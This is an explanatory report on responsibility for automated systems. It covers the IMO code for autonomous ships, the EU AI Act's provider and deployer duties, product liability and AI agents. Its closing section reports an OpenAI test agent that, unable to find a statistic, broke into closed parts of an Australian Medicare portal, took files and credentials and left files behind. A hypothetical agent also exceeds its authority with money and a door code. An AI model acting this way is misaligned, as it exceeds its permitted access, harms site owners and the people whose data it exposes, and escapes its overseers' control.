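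The discussion paper also raises the possibility of retesting modified devices against a benchmark, and the question of how to evaluate a software agent that supervises another device. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that the discussion paper does not specify what evidence a manufacturer would need for an update selected by an AI judge. For now, a company that wants to update a generative device under a plan would have to negotiate suitable tests with the FDA case by case.

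## Autonomous ships: the master's responsibility in the IMO code

In medicine, and under Britain's law on self-driving cars, a company is the main party that answers for an automated system. Shipping has long relied instead on the master, the officer in command of each merchant ship. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has kept that role in its new code for autonomous ships, even for ships with nobody aboard. The master may then work in a control room on land but stays responsible for the ship at all times, including while software navigates it.

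### The master's traditional role

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each ship to be in the charge of a qualified master. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main safety treaty for merchant ships, forbids the owner or anyone else to prevent the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety. A master can therefore refuse to sail into a storm even if the delay loses the company a customer. The master must also go to the aid of people in distress.

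These duties continue while the master is asleep. Other officers keep watch, and the master answers for organising the watches properly. This is the kind of role responsibility that the sea captain in Hart's example had for his passengers even before he started drinking.

Until recently, the rules assumed that the master was on the ship. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records that in May 2024 one delegation argued that the existing safety management rules implied this. The group had agreed a year earlier that an autonomous ship should always have a human master with the means to intervene, but that the master might not need to be aboard. In 2024 it added that a master could delegate tasks but not the overriding responsibility and authority.

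### A voluntary code, with a binding one planned for 2032

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code at its meeting from 13 to 22 May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July, but governments may choose whether to use it. It applies to cargo ships under SOLAS and supplements the existing treaties, so an autonomous ship must still follow the international rules for preventing collisions.

Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the committee is due to start planning an "experience-building phase" in December 2026 to gather evidence on how the code works in practice. It intends to begin drafting a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee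 on its 111th session*.

### One requirement, from goal to test

The adopted text, in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), has three parts. The first is introductory, the second contains principles for every autonomous ship, including the rules on the master, and the third covers particular functions, such as navigation and firefighting. The committee describes the first two parts as prescriptive and the third as goal-based. A company can therefore propose its own way of avoiding collisions, but it must have a master, however good its software is.

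Each chapter of the third part states a goal and the functional requirements for reaching it. Some requirements also have "expected performances", conditions a design should meet. The table traces the requirement on transferring control of a ship to, from or between remote operations centres, where people on land can operate it. The tests in the last row are illustrative.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
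| Goal | Remote operation is safe and secure |
| Functional requirement | The transfer of operation is safe and secure |
| Expected performance | All necessary information can pass between the ship and the centres. A transfer still works during a failure or emergency at a centre. Two places cannot control the ship at once. The ship and the centre both show clearly where control lies. Nobody loses control of the ship during the transfer |
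| Possible tests | Cut the power at one centre halfway through a transfer. Send conflicting rudder orders from two centres and check that the ship obeys only one |

The company describes the conditions for a transfer in its "concept of operations", the basis for the whole approval. It then agrees a test plan with the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Simulation can support the tests but should not replace full-scale trials. If the results are satisfactory, the flag state or an organisation it recognises issues a safety certificate for the ship. The centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

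None of these levels sets a time limit like the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157 for cars. The company and the flag state have to agree on what counts as safe, and two flag states may accept different definitions.

The certificates also cover later changes. The company should re-evaluate the concept of operations whenever it changes the hardware, software or management of the ship or the centre. A software update that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require an additional survey. As with cars, someone has to judge which updates need one.

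### Where the master may be

The master may be at a remote operations centre if nobody is aboard, but should be on the ship if there are crew or other people aboard. This addresses a concern that some participants raised in the working group in 2024 about who would command the people on a ship that had lost contact with its master.

Read literally, the rule would require a master aboard whenever a technician stayed on the ship to repair a pump. It is also hard to reconcile with the code's chapter on search and rescue. A ship with no one aboard may pick up survivors, who should then be able to communicate with the centre, but no master could join them in mid-ocean.

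Several masters may command a ship during one voyage, but only one at a time. Before taking command at a centre, a new master should have enough time to understand the ship's situation and become fully familiar with both the ship and the centre. This is more lenient than Britain's rule for cars, under which a person becomes answerable when the transition period ends, whether or not they are ready. But the requirement for enough time applies only when one master replaces another. The master remains responsible while the software controls the ship, so responsibility does not change when the software hands back control.

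A company could change masters with every shift. On a 14-day crossing with 12-hour shifts, that would mean 27 handovers, and at each one the outgoing master could forget to mention a faulty radar. Some participants in the working group feared that such frequent changes, although common on ferries, would make it hard for a master to carry out the role. Alternatively, one master could keep command for the whole crossing while qualified remote operators kept watch, and would then be responsible for the ship even when off duty and asleep.

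The centre may also be in a different country from the one where the ship is registered. Some delegations told the working group that a flag state would need the host country's agreement to oversee the centre. One pointed out that a flag state cannot treat an office on land as an extension of its territory, the way it can treat a ship.

### One master for several ships

The code does not say whether one master may answer for several ships at once. The working group supported the idea in principle in 2023 but left the conditions to the IMO's committees. Two years later the committees had still not discussed those conditions in detail, according to a draft submission by Germany, Britain and others in the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025). The draft proposed leaving the question to the experience-building phase.

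Flag states therefore have to decide case by case, with some help from the code's rules on centres that operate several ships. Such a centre should have a separate manning document for each ship and a watchkeeping plan approved by every flag state concerned. Its screens should sort alerts by ship and let staff pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. The IMO also gives the example of a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship. If the company adds a second ship, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the original approval.

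A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each ship needs the master's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one of three ships needs attention, the chance that at least one of the other two needs it as well is

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or about 10%.

With twelve ships, the chance is

1 − 0.95¹¹ = 0.43, or 43%.

These figures are probably optimistic because problems on different ships are not independent. Ships on the same route meet the same storm, and a fault in shared software can affect them all at once. The code accounts for this danger by treating an abnormal situation involving more than one ship as an alarm.

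### When the link fails

The connection between ship and centre should survive any single failure. If it still breaks or becomes too weak, the ship should, when necessary, enter a "fallback state" that its designers have defined in advance. The code does not specify what this state should be. In open water, a ship might slow down and hold its position. Near a coast, it might drop anchor, which the code says it should be able to do by itself. In a busy shipping lane, stopping could be more dangerous than continuing. The company therefore has to assess the risk of each fallback state and may need to provide more than one.

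The ship should also be able to notify its remote operators that it has entered a fallback state, but it cannot do so if it has lost every connection. The operators would then have to infer the fallback from the loss of contact and warn other ships by other means. If the fallback state fails, the company's contingency plans apply.

The master remains responsible throughout, including when the communications link is lost. Under another rule, the master should have the means to intervene when necessary, but there may be none without a link. During that period, the master can fairly answer mostly for earlier work. The navigation system may not use or modify a voyage plan until the master has approved it, so a master who approved a route through an area with known poor coverage would have to explain that decision.

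### A collision at night

Suppose a master ashore is responsible for three cargo ships with nobody aboard. One of them, an ore carrier, is navigating itself at night when it approaches a fishing boat that is hauling in its nets. The collision rules require the ore carrier to keep clear. Its software wrongly expects the boat to move, but does send an alert when the two are 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 15 knots. They will collide in

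3 ÷ 15 × 60 = 12 minutes.

The ore carrier must begin its turn while the boat is still at least 1 mile away, so the master has 8 minutes to act. But he is dealing with an engine-room fire on his second ship and opens the alert after 10 minutes, when the boat is half a mile away. The override works immediately, as specified in the code, but the ships collide and two of the boat's crew are killed.

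| Party | What the code expects | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Responsibility for safe operation at all times | He intervened too late |
| Company | Enough qualified people, including for emergencies | Nobody else was free to take the alert |
| Flag state | Approval of the manning of the ships and the centre | It accepted one master for three ships without considering two emergencies at once |
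| Software developer | Collision avoidance that follows the rules, and software that others can audit | The system misjudged the fishing boat |

The master had eight minutes, far more time than the operator in Tempe had. That would probably have been enough for someone watching only the ore carrier, but he may have been right to deal with the fire first. If a colleague was available and he failed to pass on the ore carrier's alerts, he has a case to answer. If he was alone, the main fault lies with the company that arranged the shift, and the flag state should explain why it approved the arrangement.

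Investigators should be able to tell these cases apart. The company should keep a complete record of the ship's operation, including its automated decisions, for at least 30 days, and give it to the authorities on request.

The code does not settle who pays or whether anyone has committed an offence. The victims' families would normally claim against the shipowner, who is generally liable for the negligence of the master and crew. If a court found that the master had done his best and found no other fault on the owner's side, the claim might fail. During the committee's discussions, one country stressed the importance of liability for highly autonomous ships, including possible strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The adopted code contains no strict liability rule.

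### Responsibility without enough control

There are good reasons to keep a single answerable officer. A coastguard that sees a ship heading for rocks needs one person who can order it to turn, and has no time to find out which supplier wrote the navigation software. At Boeing, knowledge of MCAS was scattered among many people, and the chief project engineer did not know its most dangerous features. A master has a duty to bring such information together. The master also has a protected power to overrule the company, which Uber's operator never had. Many treaties already place duties on "the master", so they would need fewer amendments to cover autonomous ships if the office were kept.

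One objection is that a remote master's responsibility exceeds their control. Masters have always answered for things they did not do themselves, but a master aboard can get to know the officers, give them standing orders and tell them when to call for help. A remote master did not train the navigation software and may learn of an update only when the company announces it. If the company assigns three ships to one master, the master also loses control over how much time they can give each ship. The master could then become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

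To prevent this, the code calls on companies to give remote operators "ample time and sufficient information" to take over, and requires software that operators can understand and override. But operators are also expected to be ready at all times to take over automated functions without risk to the outcome. Nobody could promise that for three ships at once, so by the criteria of Porter and colleagues, the duty is clear but not achievable.

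A sound version of the master's role would keep the master answerable to the authorities for every ship, but make blame depend on whether the company had provided enough staff, information and time. The master's traditional authority could help if it included the right to refuse to take on another ship, just as a master may refuse to sail. The code tells companies to maintain the master's overriding authority but does not mention this use of it. In May 2026 the committee decided that separate rules on delegating the master's tasks were unnecessary for now.

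The first commercial ships may not fully test the objection. In June 2026 four companies agreed to study a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as open ocean, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). The industry widely sees this as the most realistic form of autonomous shipping in the near term. Such a ship would still have people aboard, including its master under the code.

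## The EU AI Act: dividing duties between provider and deployer

The code for autonomous ships could build on the office of master, which every maritime country recognises. Lending, recruitment and education have no such office, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers all of them with one scheme. It places most duties on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, in the definition quoted by the German engineering association VDE, is anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, the seller is normally the provider and the bank is the deployer.

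The Act's certification duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. The second is AI with a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring), law enforcement, migration and justice. A system in these areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people, as a credit scorer does.

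### What each party must do

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions for use |
| Data | Check that training and test data are suitable, and look for bias | Ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Performance | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Monitor the system in use |
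| Human oversight | Build in the means, or specify what the deployer should do | Assign competent people |
| Records | Write the technical documentation and make the system log events | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Faults | Correct them and report serious incidents | Suspend use if the system presents a risk, and tell the provider and the authority |
| People affected | Give the deployer the information it needs | Tell people that it uses the system to help make decisions about them |

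According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a bank must also assess a credit scorer's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who will be affected, how people will oversee the system and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The Act eases some of a bank's other duties because banks already have a regulator. If a bank complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law, the Act treats its duty to monitor the system as fulfilled.

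### Two halves of human oversight

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

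*Article 26*, in the same edition, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the deployer may organise their work as it sees fit.

Suppose the credit scorer shows a loan officer which facts lowered an applicant's score and lets her reverse a refusal. The provider has done its half. The bank then gives her 120 refusals to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves

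480 ÷ 120 = 4 minutes

for each. If it takes 15 minutes to read an applicant's payslips and bank statements, she can properly review only 32. Her authority may be weak too, for example if she needs a manager's signature to reverse a refusal but not to confirm one. The Act doesn't mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies the duty. Uber could have produced a chart with an operator on it too.

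Splitting oversight also gives each party someone to blame. If the officer misses an error, the bank can call the display misleading, and the provider can say the bank overworked her. The logs may help settle the dispute if they record how long she had each case open and how often she disagreed with the system.

Her signature also does not settle who made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, itself makes an automated decision under data protection law when it calculates a score on which a lender draws strongly in deciding whether to grant a loan. If the lender nearly always follows the score, having a person at the end of the process does not make the score a mere recommendation.

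### Who carries out the assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Sometimes this involves a "notified body", a testing organisation that a member state has designated. The table combines the original *Article 43* with the changes made by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

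| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies the relevant standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body, or a public authority for some police and migration systems |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, including credit, recruitment and education | The provider |
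| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own sector's law |

When a provider assesses its own system, it checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. This is self-certification without the objective standards that American carmakers have to meet. Under the AI Act, a credit-scoring company must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the company itself judges whether it has.

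National authorities can inspect the documentation later, and breaches of the main duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. In the meantime, an applicant may be refused a loan by a system that nobody outside the company has examined. The Commission can also require assessment by notified bodies in the other seven areas, taking account of how well self-assessment works and whether enough qualified bodies exist.

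### When a buyer becomes the provider

Under the amended *Article 25*, another company takes over the provider's duties if it does one of three things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

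A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if the company that changed it never sells it.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it still has to help the new provider. The Digital Omnibus specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and targeted access for testing. It also made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. That exception is useful to the provider of a general writing assistant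 but seems useless to the provider of a credit scorer, which is high-risk from the start.

### A bank retrains its credit scorer

Suppose that in 2028, once the duties apply, a bank buys a new model from a software company to score applicants for personal loans. The company's conformity assessment covers yearly retraining on a bank's own repayment records, provided each new version approves at least 85% of creditworthy applicants in every age group.

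| Step | What the bank does | Provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the model as sold | The company | The bank only uses the system |
| 2 | Retrains it on its repayment records; the lowest approval rate in any age group is 87%, for people under 25 | The company | It planned this change and the result meets its condition |
| 3 | Adds data on customers' spending and retrains again; the rate for people under 25 falls to 79%, but the bank uses the new version anyway | Probably the bank | The company did not plan for the new data, and the change affects data quality and accuracy |
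| 4 | Uses the scores to price life insurance | The bank | The purpose has changed, and pricing life insurance is also high-risk |

Step 3 affects many people. If 2,000 creditworthy people under 25 apply each year, the bank will refuse

2,000 × (0.87 − 0.79) = 160

more of them than before. As the provider, it would have to carry out a new assessment, and it could not honestly declare that the system complied without examining why the model had become worse for young people. The test has a weakness even at step 2, because a bank can observe repayment only among people to whom it lent money. Its records contain little direct evidence about applicants it wrongly turned away.

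Step 4 would make the bank the provider even if it had skipped step 3. The second route in Article 25 applies because the scorer was already high-risk. The third route would apply if the bank took a general-purpose chatbot and instructed it to score applicants. If the bank instead used the model only to detect fraud, the new use would not be high-risk, because Annex III exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring. In all these cases, the software company remains the provider of the unmodified model it sells to other banks.

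Some smaller changes are harder to classify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, discusses a shop that buys software to rank job applicants. The shop might extend it from entry-level posts to every vacancy, retrain it on the latest year of applications, or use the seller's own settings to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The paper finds it unclear which of these changes would count as substantial. The project behind it received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold for substantial changes, but the law is still ambiguous. If the bank raised its pass mark from 600 to 650, for example, it would refuse more people without changing the model. A sensible rule would make the software company responsible for any setting within the range it had tested, and the bank responsible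 for any setting outside it.

### Planned changes and who plans them

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The bank's engineers retrain their model by hand, so this rule may not cover their changes. But step 2 needs no new assessment anyway, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned.

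The provider can therefore influence who will answer for later versions. As CERRE points out, how broadly to define the first assessment is a strategic choice. A broad plan keeps more versions under the provider's responsibility, which customers will like, but the provider must show that all of them would comply. A narrow plan requires less evidence but turns more customers into providers, including small firms that never expected to assess an AI system.

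The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work similarly, except that the FDA reviews each plan before the manufacturer can use it. For credit scoring, the provider writes the plan, judges it adequate and applies it. A provider could plan for "retraining on relevant data" with no limits on the result, and the omission might go unnoticed until an authority asked for the file.

Even a good plan can miss a change's effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates its model under an approved plan, which makes the model more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed their software. Neither provider has made a substantial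 modification. The hospital is the only party that sees both systems, but as a deployer it may lack the technical knowledge to spot the problem.

### The law in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them that July because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
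| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product safety laws |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring systems after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the areas in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

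The missing standards would turn the Act's goals into tests. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported in mid-2026 that work on the standards was continuing. If the standards are late again, the software company will have to work out for itself what accuracy is appropriate, and makers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body unless the Commission writes substitute specifications.

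Guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In June CERRE was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification and on duties along the supply chain, the two subjects that matter most to the bank.

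The Digital Omnibus also clarified that a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a credit scorer before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares companies from reassessing everything at once. It also gives a lender with an ageing model a reason not to improve it, since a significant change would trigger all the duties. A model that becomes less accurate as the economy changes could therefore stay in use for years.

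### Compensation after an update

The AI Act sets duties and fines but does not provide for compensation. Compensation is partly covered by the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that day to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, the model for the English statute that Burton and colleagues discuss.

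The new directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. As before, an injured person has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, or if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a victim in court.

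The largest change for adaptive systems concerns time. The new directive keeps the old defence for defects that arose after the maker supplied the product, but removes it for certain defects within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else, or if it authorises another company's modification. It then remains liable for defects that come from:

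- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a related digital service, such as a supply of traffic data to a navigation system;
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe;
- a substantial modification.

Under the new directive, a court must consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety. Under its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. In the case of the delivery robot that taught itself the manoeuvre that broke a man's wrist, the manufacturer would have to pay whether or not it could have predicted the manoeuvre. This deals with the case that worried Matthias, but it does not establish that anyone deserves blame.

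The maker keeps some defences. It is not liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the robot's owner failed to install it. In most countries it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the robot was under its control. That defence could reopen part of the gap for very unusual behaviour, though it fails if other experts already knew of the problem. If the grocery chain substantially modified the robot without the maker's authorisation and put it back into service, the chain would count as the manufacturer, much as the bank becomes the provider under the AI Act.

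The directive would do little for the 160 young people refused loans. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. These applicants would have to rely on data protection law, discrimination law or national rules on fault.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. As a result, someone harmed by a robot's software has an easier route to compensation than someone harmed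 by a credit scorer, even though the AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk.

### One scheme for many sectors

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. She calls the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Postponing a duty certainly does not make it fit a sector better.

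The Act's concepts come from product safety law, which assumes a product with a maker, a purpose and a date of sale. A scanner fits that description, but a credit model that every bank retrains on different data fits it less well, and the hospital's linked systems fit it badly. Another complaint, from sectors with established regulators, is that a manufacturer may have to prove much the same thing under two laws.

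The EU has accepted part of this argument. Most of the Act never applied directly to aircraft, cars and marine equipment. Its requirements apply to them through their own sectors' rules, as in EASA's proposal on aviation AI. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. It also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, so that companies can skip the duplicate duty.

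One argument for common duties is that AI poses the same risks in different sectors. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, all of which can occur in AI that controls a lift or assesses a loan. Before the Act, many of the uses in Annex III also had no product regulator. No authority approved recruitment software before sale, for example, so relying on each sector's own rules would have left some sectors with none. Common definitions also help suppliers, since a company that sells one model to banks and employers can document it once.

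This argument is strongest for duties that vary little between sectors, such as keeping logs, disclosing known weaknesses and giving overseers enough authority. It is weaker for deciding how accurate a system must be or which updates need a new assessment, because wrong refusals of credit and missed fractures require different evidence. The new arrangement for machinery separates the two kinds of duty reasonably well. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect the AI Act's and protect people to a consistent level, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Engineers who know the machines can still adapt the tests.

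## AI agents: responsibility without a binding certificate

Most duties in the EU AI Act depend on the purpose for which a provider assessed its system, but a software agent may have no fixed purpose. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes an instruction, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's database. The same agent can compare insurance quotes and pay invoices. An agent that ranks job applicants in the EU falls under the Act's high-risk rules, but the Act has no certificate for general-purpose agents.

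An authority can restrict a self-driving car to motorways in good weather. An agent with a browser can reach almost any public website, and the owners of those sites change them without telling whoever tested the agent. Long tasks make testing harder still. Suppose an agent stays within its authority in 99.9% of its actions, and each action is independent of the others. A tester who checks 100 separate actions has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But over a task of 200 actions, the chance that the agent oversteps at least once is

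1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.18, or 18%.

### Who decides and who can stop it

Suppose a letting agency subscribes to an AI agent that arranges repairs. A start-up built the agent on another company's language model. The office manager types "get the boiler in flat 4 fixed this week" and goes to lunch. The agent orders a new boiler for £2,400 and gives the tenant's door code to a plumber it found online.

| Party | What it decides | What it can stop | What it cannot easily control |
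|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How to train the model and which requests it should refuse | It can change or withdraw the model, or cut off a customer | The tools that customers connect |
| Builder of the agent (the start-up) | The agent's standing instructions, tools and default limits | It can remove a tool or require approval for some actions | The model's behaviour after the developer updates it |
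| Deploying organisation (the letting agency) | Which accounts, data and money the agent can use | It can revoke the agent's access | How the agent plans a task |
| User (the office manager) | The task | She can cancel it, if she notices in time | The steps the agent takes while she is away |
| Third party (the tenant, or the owner of a website the agent visits) | The tenant decides nothing; a website owner sets the terms of access | A website owner can block the agent, if it recognises it | Who sent the agent, and why |

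Other companies may belong on the list. *Did OpenAI's models go rogue?*, a blog post by the IT company Databarracks about a separate OpenAI incident, adds the vendor whose software had the weakness and the infrastructure supplier.

Courts have given a fairly clear answer for the simplest case, in which a business's software misleads its own customer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after the chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The letting agency could expect the same treatment if its AI agent misled one of its landlord clients. The agency could then try to recover the money from the start-up, and the start-up from the developer, but their contracts may rule this out. The tenant has no contract with the start-up or the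 developer.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The agent was an internal test model without the safety measures in OpenAI's public products. When it could not find the figure, it entered parts of the site that were closed to the public, took internal files and left files of its own. OpenAI's models also accessed websites of two health bodies and a crime statistics bureau that month. The company says its models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

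Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government gave to parliament, to reconstruct much of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and informs Victoria's health department |
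| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| 18 September | OpenAI informs the crime statistics bureau |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |
| 24 September | OpenAI informs the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare |
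| 28 September | OpenAI apologises publicly |

From the breach to the prime minister's office, the news took about

54 + 29 + 9 = 92 days.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, then waited 29 days before telling Services Australia. The last nine days passed within the Australian government.

In its first email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc's later account lists login credentials among the things the agent took. Early notices will often contain mistakes, so a reporting duty needs to cover corrections too.

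OpenAI was the developer, builder, deployer and user of this agent. Nobody could blame a supplier or a customer, so responsibility was about as easy to assign as it can be in the chain. Certification before sale would still have missed the agent, because it was not for sale. It acted on the public internet during training and evaluation, while OpenAI was still finding out how it behaved.

### Who accepted responsibility

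In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models accessing the sites "in ways they were not authorised to" and for handling its response badly. It promised credits to help governments and businesses strengthen their cyber defences, and a taskforce of outside Australian experts that is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. By then the company had confirmed access to data within at least five Australian government websites. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon testified that OpenAI had delayed warning the agencies because it wanted to understand the facts first, and conceded that it should have warned them much sooner, even with partial information. He agreed that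 Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself. He advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites.

That advice is sensible, and Services Australia did have a role responsibility to secure its portal. But weak security does not entitle anyone to enter, and the agency could not have planned for an experiment it knew nothing about. OpenAI had the main duty to watch what the agent did, because it had decided to run the agent without its usual safeguards and with access to the internet.

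The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own response, finding that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Officials did not consider the breach's wider implications early enough because they were unsure how novel it was.

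OpenAI has thus accepted moral responsibility in Porter and colleagues' sense, by explaining itself and admitting fault. Its legal position is less certain. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for a statistic, and the agent is not a person. Several Australian experts called for a prosecution. When a reporter asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he did not directly answer.

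### What Australia proposes

On 10 November Albanese's government announced a plan for an AI safety regulator and mandatory safeguards, with legislation to follow in 2027. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach their safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the checks. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and maintain security controls during development as well as deployment. The plan could therefore cover an agent like the one in June, which a scheme limited to products on sale would not cover.

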